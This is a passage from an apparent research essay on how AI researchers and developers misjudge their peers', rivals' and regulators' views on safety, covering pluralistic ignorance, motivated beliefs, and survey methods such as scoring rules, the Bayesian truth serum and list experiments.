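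Even a modest difference in willingness to speak can make a majority look like a minority. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers want a model tested for longer and 40 don't. If one in ten of the first group and three in ten of the second speak up, people hear six opinions for more testing and twelve against, so only a third of the opinions they hear favour it. If half of the six conclude they are outnumbered and stop talking, the share falls to a fifth, although nobody has changed their mind. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process a spiral of silence.

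People in a large group also judge its views by its most visible members. Miller cites prison studies in which guards and inmates each thought their own side was more hostile to the other than it was. In one study, the most hardline guards and inmates tended to appoint themselves spokesmen.

A group's loudest members can make it look more progressive than it is. In the early 1970s, students at Vassar, an American college with a liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their peers were. The psychologist who studied them attributed this to a conspicuous minority, the most liberal students and staff. Miller argues that people speak up more readily when their opinion matches what the group is known for. So the direction of the error depends on the group's reputation, and employees of a company that prides itself on caution could overestimate how cautious their colleagues are.

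People also judge others' opinions by established practice, which can be slow to change. Many white Americans went along with segregation after they had privately stopped supporting it, because they thought other white people still supported it. If concern about AI is growing, as the rise in researchers' estimates of extinction risk suggests, the same lag would make researchers underestimate how worried their colleagues are.

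### What people believe about climate opinion

Researchers have tested these ideas extensively on climate change. Leviston and co-authors (2013) asked Australians for their own views and what they thought other Australians believed. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Australians thought only a minority saw climate change as human-caused and only a minority saw it as natural, although a majority or close to it held each view. They also greatly overestimated how many people denied that the climate was changing at all. People who denied it themselves overestimated that number the most, so false consensus and pluralistic ignorance occurred together.

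Geiger and colleagues surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries in 2022. In every country, people underestimated how many others in their country accept that humans contribute to climate change. The error ranged from about 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 21 in Brazil.

The usual explanation is that sceptics are louder than their numbers warrant and others keep quiet. A simpler one is that people generally underestimate large percentages and overestimate small ones. Acceptance was lowest in Indonesia, at 71%, and highest in Brazil, at 88%. If Geiger and colleagues measured the errors against those figures, people guessed about 64% in Indonesia and 67% in Brazil. The guesses were almost the same, although the true shares were 17 points apart. It seems more likely that people everywhere were giving a vague answer that means "most" than that sceptics in each country had skewed the guesses.

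Two other results only slightly support the explanation based on silence. Using data from 55 countries, Geiger and colleagues found that people misjudged each other's willingness to give money to fight climate change slightly more in countries with looser social norms, where they expect dissenters to speak more freely. They also told some participants the true level of acceptance in their country. If people had stayed silent because they felt outnumbered, this should have made them more willing to speak. The effect was very small at most and may have been zero. However, a single message in an online survey is a weak test, because people may need to hear their neighbours say it.

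### Do experts do better?

Experts' guesses about their peers' views can also be correlated with their own, although their own opinion should affect their guesses less than it does for students guessing about strangers, because experts know people in their field. Wynes and co-authors (2024) surveyed researchers who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The survey asked how likely they thought various climate outcomes were, such as keeping warming within the limits of the Paris Agreement, and what they thought their peers would answer. The two sets of answers were strongly correlated, and researchers with extreme expectations thought they were closer to the average than they were.

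Some correlation would be reasonable under Dawes's rule, but these researchers write reports together and read each other's papers. If a researcher knew the views of 50 peers, her own opinion would justify a difference of only 1/53, or about 2 percentage points, between her estimate and that of an equally well-informed colleague. However, researchers may know fewer of their peers' opinions than their shared work suggests. By writing a scientific assessment together, they learn what their colleagues have published, but not necessarily how hopeful those colleagues are about governments. Researchers in one discipline or country may also hear mostly from people who are unusually gloomy or hopeful.

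An AI researcher can read thousands of her peers' papers without learning whether any of them would postpone a release for safety reasons.

### Why other people's conduct looks worse

Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007) found that American scientists rated their own conduct as closer to the shared norms of science, such as sharing results openly, than other scientists' conduct. This is hard to explain if people assume that others resemble them, because careful people would then expect care from others.

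People can believe they behave better than their peers and still show false consensus. Suppose a careful scientist rates her own conduct 9 out of 10 and her peers' 7, while a less careful one rates his own 6 and his peers' 5. Both rate themselves above their peers, but the more careful one also rates her peers higher. Someone can therefore overestimate how many people share her values and still believe that most of them don't live up to those values as well as she does.

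Scientists may be flattering themselves when they rate their own conduct above their peers'. But they could also reach that conclusion honestly from one-sided information. A researcher knows about the extra test she ran at the weekend and the result she decided not to oversell. She doesn't see her colleagues do the same, but she hears about it when one of them cuts a corner. The scientists may also have been right about their peers, since this kind of survey compares two ratings and has no independent record of how anyone behaved.

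False consensus can add to the distrust. In the sandwich-board experiment, students also rated the personalities of one person who had supposedly worn the sign and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused. Students who had agreed showed a slight tendency the other way. Ross and colleagues argue that people who think their own choice is normal explain the other choice by the character of whoever made it. By the same logic, an engineer who would delay a release might think a colleague who wouldn't is reckless, when he is actually worried about a deadline, and he might think she is an alarmist.

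### Predictions for AI researchers

The table sets out what each explanation would lead us to expect. These are predictions, not findings.

| Explanation | What AI researchers should get wrong |
|---|---|
| People generalise from their own view | Supporters of more safety work give higher estimates of support than opponents do, especially if they know few colleagues' views or the question is vague |
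| People keep quiet | Both camps underestimate support for a delay where asking for one is awkward |
| A minority is louder | Both camps overestimate the loud side, which may be the cautious one at a company known for caution |
| People judge opinions by visible conduct | Both camps underestimate concern among researchers who keep releasing models |
| People know more about their own good conduct | Most researchers think they are more careful than their peers |
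| People guess towards the middle | Both camps underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities |

These explanations sometimes predict opposite errors. At a company known for caution, loud safety advocates would make support for a delay look larger than it is, while a habit of guessing towards the middle would make a large majority look smaller. A ten-point underestimate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

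The NLP metasurvey tested some of these predictions, but most of its respondents were academics and it did not test for false consensus. Respondents' largest errors are consistent with both the influence of outspoken people and a tendency to guess towards the middle. On catastrophic risk, their average prediction was close to the actual figure, so neither people keeping quiet about their views nor outspoken people seem to have distorted the group's overall impression in 2022.

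### When employers hire like-minded people

Hiring can produce what looks like false consensus even if nobody gives their own opinion too much weight. Imagine two companies with 100 researchers each, where 80 researchers at the first and 20 at the second would support a delay to test a dangerous model. Every researcher follows Dawes's rule and knows the views of ten colleagues who are typical of their company.

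| | Supporters' estimate | Opponents' estimate | True share at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First company** | 77% | 69% | 80% |
| **Second company** | 31% | 23% | 20% |

These are good estimates of support at the researchers' own companies. They miss by 11 points at most, and supporters and opponents differ by only 8. But if the researchers gave the same answers when asked about the two companies together, where true support is 50%, those at the first company would guess far too high and those at the second far too low. If a survey combined all 200 answers, supporters' estimates would average 68% and opponents' 32%. That 36-point gap would look like strong egocentric bias, but most of it would come from where people work.

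Researchers can misjudge the field when they treat their colleagues as a random sample of it. Employers choose people who fit in, and people choose employers they approve of. Resignations over safety make the remaining staff even less typical. An employee's impression of her own team is therefore much weaker evidence about other companies than about the team itself.

People may not project their own views onto rivals. Krueger and Clement mention an earlier experiment in which students gave their own answers too much weight when judging people in general and people of their own gender, but not when judging the other gender. If AI researchers treat rival companies as a different kind of group, a careful engineer will expect care from her colleagues but not from engineers at rival companies, and she could be wrong about both.

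The prison studies suggest something similar about regulators. Developers and officials often deal with each other through lobbyists, lawyers and politicians, whose job is to defend a position, so each side could come to see the other as more hardline than most of its members are.

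## Can it pay a developer to misjudge rivals or regulators?

In theory, a developer can benefit from misjudging rivals or regulators. One who expects regulators to step in has less to worry about, and one who thinks rivals are reckless can rush without feeling guilty. Economists call a belief motivated if people hold it partly because it is comfortable or useful, not only because the evidence supports it. Experimenters have changed people's beliefs by changing what those people stood to gain. It is much less certain that AI developers misjudge others for this reason, and most of what is known about their hopes for regulators is evidence against it.

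### What people get from a comforting belief

In *Mindful Economics*, a review of research on motivated beliefs, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in. A comforting belief is pleasant straight away because it gives people hope rather than dread. It can also be useful, since confident people persevere with long projects and convince others more easily. The harm comes later, if the belief leads to a bad decision.

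*The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2015) describes an extreme case from a study that followed 700 people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that greatly shortens life. As symptoms worsened, clinicians' estimates of the probability that participants had the disease rose as high as 99%, but participants' own average estimate stayed close to 40%. Even among those clinicians put at 99%, fewer than 5% took the genetic test, which is fully accurate. Participants also made much the same decisions about retirement, divorce and money as people with no risk, so they seem to have believed the estimates they gave the researchers.

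People usually deceive themselves without meaning to, by paying less attention to bad news, forgetting it or finding reasons to doubt it. Intelligence is little protection, because clever people are also good at finding reasons. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which the people who scored best on tests of reasoning and numeracy were more likely than others to explain away unwelcome evidence, though only on charged subjects such as gun control.

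### A founder who hopes for a regulator

Suppose the founder of an AI company expects her system to cause harm of 100 unless a regulator acts, in which case it will cause none. The true chance that the regulator acts is 0.3, so the expected harm is 70. She can take a precaution that costs 10 and cuts the expected harm by a fifth. She also worries, and worry costs her 0.2 times the harm she expects. (All these numbers are invented.)

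If she sees the situation accurately, she takes the precaution. It lowers the expected harm from 70 to 56 and her worry from 14 to 11.2. Including 10 for the precaution itself, her total loss is 77.2, compared with 84 without it.

Now suppose she has persuaded herself that the chance is 0.7. She expects harm of only 30, so the precaution seems to save her 6 in harm and 1.2 in worry. That is less than it costs, so she skips it. The true expected harm is still 70, but her worry adds only 6, for a total of 76. Skipping the precaution leaves her 4 worse off before counting worry, but she saves 5.2 in worry, so she is better off deceiving herself.

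The result depends on how much harm worry itself does. If that harm is 0.1 times the expected harm instead of 0.2, the realist loses 71.6 and the self-deceiver loses 73, so self-deception is no longer an advantage. Their losses are equal at about 0.15. The table also includes a founder who is only mildly optimistic.

| Believed chance that the regulator acts | Takes the precaution? | Total cost if worry is weighted at 0.2 | Total cost if worry is weighted at 0.1 |
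|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the truth) | Yes | 77.2 | 71.6 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 74 | 70 |
| 0.7 | No | 76 | 73 |

The mild optimist does best of the three because she worries less and still takes the precaution. With worry weighted at 0.2, she would skip it only if she put the chance above about 0.58. So even if a survey found that developers overestimate regulators, their optimism might not make them less careful.

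The founder in this example bears all the harm herself, which is unrealistic. If she bears half and outsiders bear the rest, her own expected loss is 35. The precaution then saves her 7 in harm and 1.4 in worry, less than its cost of 10, so she skips it even if she sees the situation accurately. Believing in the regulator now has no downside for her and saves her 4 in worry. The precaution is still worth taking for society, since it prevents 14 in harm at a cost of 10, but correcting her belief would only make her more anxious. She would have to bear about 60% of the harm before an accurate belief led her to take the precaution.

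Bénabou and Tirole expect people to distort a belief more readily when being wrong does them little harm. The usual example is a voter, whose single vote almost never decides an election. Similarly, an engineer's opinion of regulators has hardly any effect on what a large AI company releases. The chief executive's opinion matters much more, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

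### How denial spreads through a group

In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks when one group member's wishful thinking makes wishful thinking more tempting for the others. In his model, the members work on a joint project in three stages.

1. Everyone receives the same news about the project, which is good with probability q and bad otherwise. If the news is bad, each member either faces it or denies it.
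2. Each member decides whether to carry on, at a cost of c, or stop. Meanwhile they look forward to the outcome or dread it, and this feeling is worth s times the payoff they expect.
3. The payoffs arrive. Each member gets θ[αe + (1 − α)E]. Here e is 1 for a member who carried on and 0 for one who stopped, and E is the average of the same number for everyone else. The project's value, θ, is θ_H after good news and θ_L after bad news. A low α means that members depend heavily on one another.

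Members can't believe whatever they like. Someone who knows that she tends to dismiss bad news will be a little suspicious of her own optimism. If she faces bad news with probability λ and can't remember any, the chance that the news really was good is

q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)].

If she always faces bad news, this is 1 and she can trust her memory completely. If she never does, it is q, and she knows no more than before the news came.

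To see how the members affect one another, suppose good news has a probability of 0.8, the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad, α is 0.2, carrying on costs 1, and feelings count for 0.25 of the expected payoff. The table shows what one member gets when bad news arrives, depending on what she and the others do.

| | She faces the news | She denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **The others face it** | 0 | −0.5 |
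| **The others deny it** | −10 | −9.5 |

Denial makes her carry on, so she loses 1 in effort and 2 in damage from her own work, a total of 3 whatever the others do. How much better denial makes her feel depends on the others. If they face the news, they stop, and a realist has nothing to dread. Denial would let her look forward to a payoff of 10, a feeling worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 she loses. If the others deny the news, they carry on and reduce her payoff by 8, and a realist also suffers 2 in dread. In a group that always denies bad news, she can't fully trust her own optimism, so denial lets her expect a payoff of 6, a feeling worth 1.5. Denial therefore improves her feelings by 3.5, which is more than the 3 she loses, so she is better off denying the news.

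The same people could receive the same news and either all accept it or all deny it, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change. When they deny it, each member does so because the others' behaviour has made the truth more unpleasant. They aren't copying each other or misled by each other's silence, as people are in the cases of pluralistic ignorance.

Denial spreads in this way only if θ_L is negative, which means that people who carry on after bad news harm the rest of the group. If θ_L is positive, their optimism helps everyone. A player who keeps running in a losing match makes the defeat less bad for her teammates, so they find it easier to admit that they are losing. Bénabou also derives the condition under which a group could settle into either realism or denial:

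(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

In the example, the condition is 4 < 8, so both are possible. It is easiest to meet when bad news is rare but disastrous and the members depend heavily on one another.

Once the others are in denial, each member does better by joining them, but the group does worse than if everyone were realistic. A member of the realistic group gets an average of 9.2 across good and bad news, while a member of the denying group gets 6.5. Part of the loss comes in good times, when people who always deny bad news can't be sure that good news is real.

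Groups in denial also have a reason to silence anyone who reminds them of the bad news, so Bénabou argues that organisations should protect dissenters in advance. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar for AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They think developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in a developer's argument that a system is safe.

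### Would it happen among AI companies?

Bénabou's condition for denial to spread is plausible for frontier developers, since a company that presses on with a dangerous system also endangers its competitors. With worry weighted at 0.1, self-deception didn't benefit the founder. But suppose other companies also expect the regulator to act, so they skip precautions. If it doesn't act, they add 50 to the harm she suffers, and she can't reduce that part. A realistic founder's total loss would now be 110.1 and a self-deceiving founder's 109.5, so other companies' optimism has made self-deception worthwhile for her.

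Bénabou expects collective denial mainly where a new and complex technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of causing a disaster, and where people can't easily leave or have staked their money and reputation on the outcome. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. Most never sold it, though they could have at almost any point. He also expects denial to spread from the top, because managers' mistakes hurt workers more than the reverse. If he is right, staff at an AI company will tend to adopt their leaders' view of regulators, whether or not it is realistic.

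Frontier AI companies fit this description fairly well, but so do many companies that never deceived themselves. The theory is also better tested for individuals than for groups. Bénabou wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and official inquiries, such as those into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Investigators found that NASA's engineers and managers had repeatedly reinterpreted signs of trouble as acceptable, but warning signs are much easier to recognise after an accident.

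### Two convenient beliefs with opposite errors

Developers who would rather not act can justify it by overestimating how committed others are to keeping AI safe. Those who would rather go faster can justify that by underestimating their rivals' commitment and arguing that they must lead because their rivals are reckless. A developer could make both errors, trusting regulators too much and rivals too little, and a survey that averaged the two might show almost no error.

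The two beliefs also benefit a developer in different ways. Expecting others to keep a system safe reduces worry, while believing that rivals are reckless increases worry but can reduce guilt. In the first assurance game described earlier, suppose a company's executives know there is an 80% chance that its rival will be careful. Being careful is then worth 3.2 to the company and rushing 2.8. Rushing would also bring the executives personal prestige worth 1, but guilt would cancel that gain if they believed care was the better choice. So they stay careful. If they can persuade themselves that the chance is only 50%, rushing looks like the better choice and the guilt disappears. They then rush and get 3.8 instead of 3.2, while the company loses 0.4 and the rival may lose much more.

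People seem to misjudge others in this way. Bénabou's 2015 lecture lists demonstrations of self-deception about morality, including an experiment by Di Tella and colleagues on people who avoid acting altruistically by distorting their beliefs about how altruistic others are.

### Do developers leave safety to others?

The most direct evidence on the first belief comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, June 2026), a study based on interviews with 35 developers at IBM. They build AI agents, systems that can use software tools and take several steps towards a goal on a user's behalf. Fifteen described having limited responsibility for some risks, either because another team had built the component or because they thought the risk was outside their job. One said "I'm the tech guy", left the remaining problems to the organisation and called regulation "not really my concern".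 Another thought the office worker using an agent was to blame if it worked badly.

However, someone can say that a risk is another person's job without believing that the other person is dealing with it. One developer complained that there was "no one ready to take the responsibility". Another team depended on a tool with a security flaw that its makers didn't consider a priority, so the team looked for workarounds. Leaving some risks to others can also be sensible, because no engineer at a large company can check everything. To show that these developers were deceiving themselves, Lee and colleagues would have had to ask the developers what they thought other teams were doing, then check whether they were right.

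Wishful thinking doesn't explain some of the answers well. When the developers ranked risks, several gave more priority to those they didn't yet know how to fix, whereas people trying to avoid worry would be tempted not to think about such risks. Some were also frank about how weak their safeguards were, and one called a disclaimer "a crappy solution". The obstacles they described were often practical, with twenty-two mentioning the engineering costs of reducing risks, ten mentioning competing business priorities, and nine mentioning time pressure. These answers sound more like the founder who bears only half the harm and knowingly skips the precaution than the one who has talked herself into trusting a regulator.

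Eleven developers ranked risks partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking the rules, and Lee and colleagues name the EU's AI Act among the laws that prompted them to act. Regulators gave these developers a reason to be careful. In the founder's example, the regulator replaces her precaution. But a regulator that punishes careless companies makes precautions more valuable, so a developer who overestimated its determination to punish would be more careful than necessary.

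All 35 interviewees worked for one company and had dealt with these risks before, so they may have been unusually conscientious. They mostly talked about faulty or leaky products, not catastrophes. Interviews are also a poor way to detect self-deception, since people who have deceived themselves don't know it.

The Pew survey of American AI experts is more relevant to hopes for government. Most of the experts doubted that their government would regulate AI effectively. If most were comforting themselves with the thought of a capable regulator, they would have given more hopeful answers. A minority could still have been doing so, and it might include people who decide on releases.

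### Are the rivals really reckless?

Lee and colleagues report nothing about how the developers saw rival companies, so we have to judge the second belief on other evidence. A belief can be convenient and still true. The staff letter of July 2026 suggested that a developer is probably right to expect rivals to keep racing, but probably wrong to think that people at those companies don't care about the danger.

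A developer who believes a rival is racing can easily come to believe that the rival would also handle a powerful system less carefully. "We must lead" follows only from the second belief, because if the rival would be just as careful, it matters less for safety who builds the system first. At most one company can be more careful than all the others, so if the leaders of four companies each believe this of their own, at least three of them are wrong. They could make this mistake without any motive, since people see more of their own good conduct than of anyone else's, but it would be an unusually profitable mistake.

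A developer's reaction to a chance to check on its rivals might reveal whether its complaints about them are an excuse. A developer that sincerely fears careless competitors should want to know what they are doing, but one that needs an excuse might prefer not to find out. Bénabou and Tirole list avoiding information, and anger at people who offer it, among the signs of motivated belief. By this test the signatories of the July letter look sincere, because they asked for tools that would make a joint slowdown possible. But asking required little of them. It would be more telling if a company that had complained about reckless rivals turned down a workable way to inspect them.

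### Motives can explain almost anything

Finding a motive for a developer's belief is no evidence that the belief is mistaken, because people can nearly always find a motive for the opposite belief too. They can say that a developer who plays down the dangers of AI is protecting profits, or that one who stresses them is making the work sound important. Trusting regulators gives a developer an excuse to do nothing, but so does thinking that regulators are useless and that preparing for their rules is a waste of time.

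Bénabou and Tirole accept that motives can push beliefs in either direction. A successful athlete, for example, may attribute past victories to luck, because feeling talented would make it harder to train. But they argue that the direction depends on which belief would be more useful in the situation the person expects. A researcher can therefore predict the direction before asking people what they believe, and their answers can show that the prediction was wrong. The objection defeats only explanations invented after seeing the answers.

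Even a correct prediction wouldn't show that people's stakes shape their judgments, because people with different stakes usually also have different information, and they may have chosen their jobs because of what they already believed. The table shows how researchers could tell these three explanations apart.

| Observation | If motive is the cause | If information is the cause | If selection is the cause |
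|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same evidence get different stakes at random | Their beliefs move apart | No difference | No difference |
| A researcher joins a frontier developer | Her belief changes even if she learns nothing new | Her belief changes as she learns more | She already held the belief before she joined |
| Someone offers evidence that might undermine a convenient belief | She may avoid it | She takes it if it is useful | She takes it if it is useful |

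Babcock and co-authors (1995) ran an experiment, described by Bénabou and Tirole, that came close to the ideal test. They gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident and randomly assigned one person to argue each side. Both also predicted how the judge had ruled, with a financial incentive to be accurate. When people learned their role before reading the file, their predictions were far apart and negotiations often stalled or broke down. When they learned it afterwards, they disagreed much less. Because both people had the same file and their roles were random, neither information nor selection can explain the gap between their predictions. The effect of timing suggests that knowing their role changed how people read the evidence.

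Evidence from real careers is harder to interpret. Cheng and co-authors (2014) studied the personal home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale to investors before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely than comparable lawyers and financial analysts to buy a home at the peak of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell. This is good evidence that they believed in the boom, because someone who knew that prices would collapse wouldn't have risked their own money on a house. Bénabou takes it as support for his theory. But people who were already optimistic about house prices may have been more likely to choose to work in mortgages.

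The same difficulty arises with the AI experts in the Pew survey, where those in the private sector were less likely than those at universities to distrust companies. Their pay or inside knowledge might explain this, but it may also be that people who distrusted companies never applied to work for one. It would be more informative to follow the same people as their stakes changed. Suppose an engineer has long insisted that rivals are reckless, then sells her shares and leaves for a university. If she soon thinks better of those rivals without having learned anything new about them, her stake in the company probably influenced her old opinion.

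## How could these beliefs be measured and checked better?

Researchers could measure how well AI developers judge one another by asking staff at several companies what they would give up for safety and what they think others would give up, then checking the answers against each other and against later events. Nobody seems to have published such a study. The methods exist, and economists and psychologists have already tried most of them on people with reasons to hide their opinions. Getting AI companies to take part will probably be harder than finding a suitable method.

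### Paying for accurate guesses

People who guess their colleagues' opinions in a survey usually lose nothing by answering carelessly or making their employer look good. Paying them for accuracy gives them a reason to think harder, but some obvious payment formulas reward dishonest answers.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival will publish its safety tests before its next release. A researcher offers to pay her €100 × (1 − |x − q|), where q is the probability she reports and x is 1 if the rival publishes and 0 if it doesn't. If she honestly reports 70%, her expected payment is 0.7 × €70 + 0.3 × €30 = €58. If she reports 100%, it is €70, so she has a financial incentive to exaggerate.

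The quadratic scoring rule solves this by squaring the error. It pays €100 × [1 − (x − q)²]. If her real belief is p, the average squared error she expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so she earns the most on average by reporting honestly. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% now earns her €79 on average, while reporting 100% earns her €70. But reporting 90% still earns her €75. An engineer who suspects that her manager will see the answers might give up €4 to look loyal, so she needs anonymity as well as payment.

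The same rule works for guesses about a share of people, where the error is the distance between the guess and the true share. If she sees a 75% chance that 30% of her colleagues would support a delay and a 25% chance that 80% would, her best answer under the quadratic rule is the weighted average, 42.5%. If the payment fell in proportion to the error instead of its square, her best answer would be 30%. Researchers who don't say how they will score a guess may therefore get different numbers from people with identical beliefs. Researchers also need to ask for exact percentages instead of the wide bands used in the NLP metasurvey.

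*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), a study of Saudi men's opinions about women working outside the home, used a contest to reward accurate guesses. Each man guessed how many of the 29 other people in his session agreed with a statement, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. A contest is easier to explain than a formula, but it can tempt people to avoid a number they expect everyone else to pick.

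Paying people for accuracy can't give them information they don't have. Caviola and Saad tied pay partly to accuracy, and their AI research and policy experts still guessed 18 points too low. Some of that error may have come from the wording of the question. One participant expected high estimates from digital minds experts because the keenest would choose to take part, and another thought less sceptical social scientists would be over-represented. Both had noticed that "your peers" could mean the whole profession or only the people who fill in the survey. Survey writers should specify which group they mean.

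### Rewarding honest opinions

A researcher can pay for accurate guesses because there is a right answer to compare them with. There is no such check on whether an engineer really would support a delay. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. She then scores

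ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(z_j / x_j).

Here k is the answer she gave, x_k is the share of people who gave it, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (for n predictions, the nth root of their product). The sum runs over all answers j, and z_j is her prediction of the share who gave answer j. Prelec also allows the sum to be multiplied by a weight, and here that weight is 1.

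The logarithm before the plus sign is the information score, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 36% of staff say they would support a delay and the geometric mean prediction was 25%, each person who said yes gets ln(0.36/0.25) ≈ 0.36. If everyone predicted 25%, each person who said no gets ln(0.64/0.75) ≈ −0.16. The sum after the plus sign is the prediction score. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, so someone who predicted 25% loses 0.03 and someone who predicted 10% loses 0.24.

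This encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. By Dawes's rule, a supporter of a delay who knows nobody else's view expects two thirds of her colleagues to agree with her. She expects the opponents to guess that only one third support it, which pulls the average prediction down to about 56%. She therefore expects her real opinion to be more common than predicted. If everyone else is honest and reasons as she does, her expected information score is about 0.14 for telling the truth and −0.63 for lying.

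These assumptions are a problem in AI companies. The serum relies on respondents starting from the same beliefs about the group, and engineers at a cautious company and a reckless one presumably don't. It also gives weaker incentives when people know one another well, because supporters and opponents then make nearly the same predictions and neither opinion looks surprisingly common. Few respondents will work through the logarithms. Lehmann (2024), who reviewed the many methods of this kind proposed since Prelec's, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

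There is some evidence that the serum works in practice. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items were invented. People who claimed to know the invented items scored badly, and paying participants by score made them more truthful.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used it in 2012 to study how scientists cut corners, a subject much closer to safety commitment. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 responded. Respondents said whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, then estimated how many other psychologists had and how many of those would admit it. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores. Instead, they told some respondents that truthful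 answers, as judged by a published algorithm, would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. They told the others only that there would be a donation.

The promise made little difference to admissions of practices that most psychologists thought defensible, but it increased admissions of some that they found harder to defend. The share who admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%. The share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, though that difference could be chance.

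John and her colleagues then used the guesses about other people to estimate how much respondents were still hiding. If 20% admit to something and respondents think that 40% of those who did it would admit it, the true figure should be 20%/0.4, or 50%. They averaged three estimates and put the share of psychologists who had falsified data at 9%, five times the share who admitted it even with the incentive. Much of that 9% comes from what psychologists suspect about each other. A study that tests whether AI researchers are too suspicious can't use their suspicions to correct the answers, although it could still use the donations.

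A smaller survey by the same team gave 133 people at a conference one of two sets of possible answers. Those who could answer "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to an average of 6 practices out of 25, while those who could answer only yes or no admitted to fewer than 4. Engineers might similarly find it easier to say how often they had kept a safety concern to themselves than whether they ever had.

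### Hiding one opinion in a list

Staff who don't trust a survey's promise of anonymity may trust a list experiment, which never asks about the sensitive statement on its own. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four statements and says only how many it agrees with. The other group sees the same four plus the sensitive one, such as "My company should have delayed its last release". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.4, about half of the staff agree with the sensitive statement, but the researchers can't tell which people those are.

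Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in a national online survey of about 1,500 married Saudi men and estimated that 80% thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, almost the same as the 82% found by asking directly. The men were apparently willing to give their real views in an anonymous survey. The gap might be larger among employees of an AI company, which would suggest that some of them hide their views even when surveyed anonymously.

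This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the number of statements people agree with typically varies by about one, a list experiment needs roughly 16 times as many respondents as a direct question to be equally precise. With 150 people in one company, the margin of error would be about 32 percentage points either way. Researchers would have to combine responses from several companies, and even then they couldn't compare any individual's opinion with her guess about her colleagues, which they need to do to detect false consensus. A list experiment is therefore most useful as a check on the direct question.

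### What 23% meant

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP, a panel that makes regular forecasts about AI. It includes more than 300 experts, 60 people with a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts and 1,400 members of the public. For one early question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each description best matched reality. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%.

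The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that the panelists had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability, and the institute changed its wording. The same mistake is easy to make with election forecasts, where a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

A panelist's best prediction of what share of the panel will choose "rapid" can differ from her own estimate of the chance of rapid progress. Suppose she thinks that chance is 20%. If rapid progress happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to claim it has. On average she expects 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26% of the panel to choose "rapid", so she should answer 26% under the quadratic rule. If only the unsquared distance counts, she should answer 10%, the more likely of her two outcomes.

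Asking what the panel will say is still a good way to measure second-order beliefs, as long as nobody reports the result as something else. Surveys about safety promises should likewise ask both what people will say and what the company will do. An engineer might expect 90% of a rival's staff to say their company kept its promise to test a model, but think there is only a 30% chance that it will really keep it.

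LEAP could add such questions cheaply, since its panelists already answer surveys regularly and explain their forecasts. But when the institute described the panel in 2025, only 20 of its experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If 60% of those 20 supported a delay, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points, even with all five companies combined.

### A study of what people would give up

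A better study would start by asking staff at each company about a concrete sacrifice. They would read a scenario in which their company has finished a model and its safety team wants more time for testing. They would then state the longest delay they would support if it cost them a tenth of that year's bonus, once assuming that rival companies carry on and once assuming that rivals wait too. Officials who work on AI would say how long a delay they would support and whether they would make it compulsory.

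Everybody would then estimate the other groups' answers and predict some events over the following year.

| Estimate or prediction | What researchers would check it against |
|---|---|
| Share of colleagues who would accept a three-month delay | The colleagues' own answers |
| Share of staff at a named rival who would accept it | The rival staff's own answers |
| Share of officials who would make it compulsory | The officials' own answers |
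| Chance that the rival publishes its safety tests by the day of its next major release | What the rival publishes |
| Chance that a regulator fines a developer or blocks a model within a year | The regulator's public decisions |

The researchers would publish the list of events in advance, define each one precisely and name outside judges for unclear cases. Otherwise, people could argue afterwards about whether a company had delayed. Some events could come from existing indices of company conduct.

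How many people would it need? Suppose 150 staff at one company answer and 60% of them would accept the delay. The standard error is the typical amount by which a figure from a random sample differs from the true one. For the 60% it is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 4 points.

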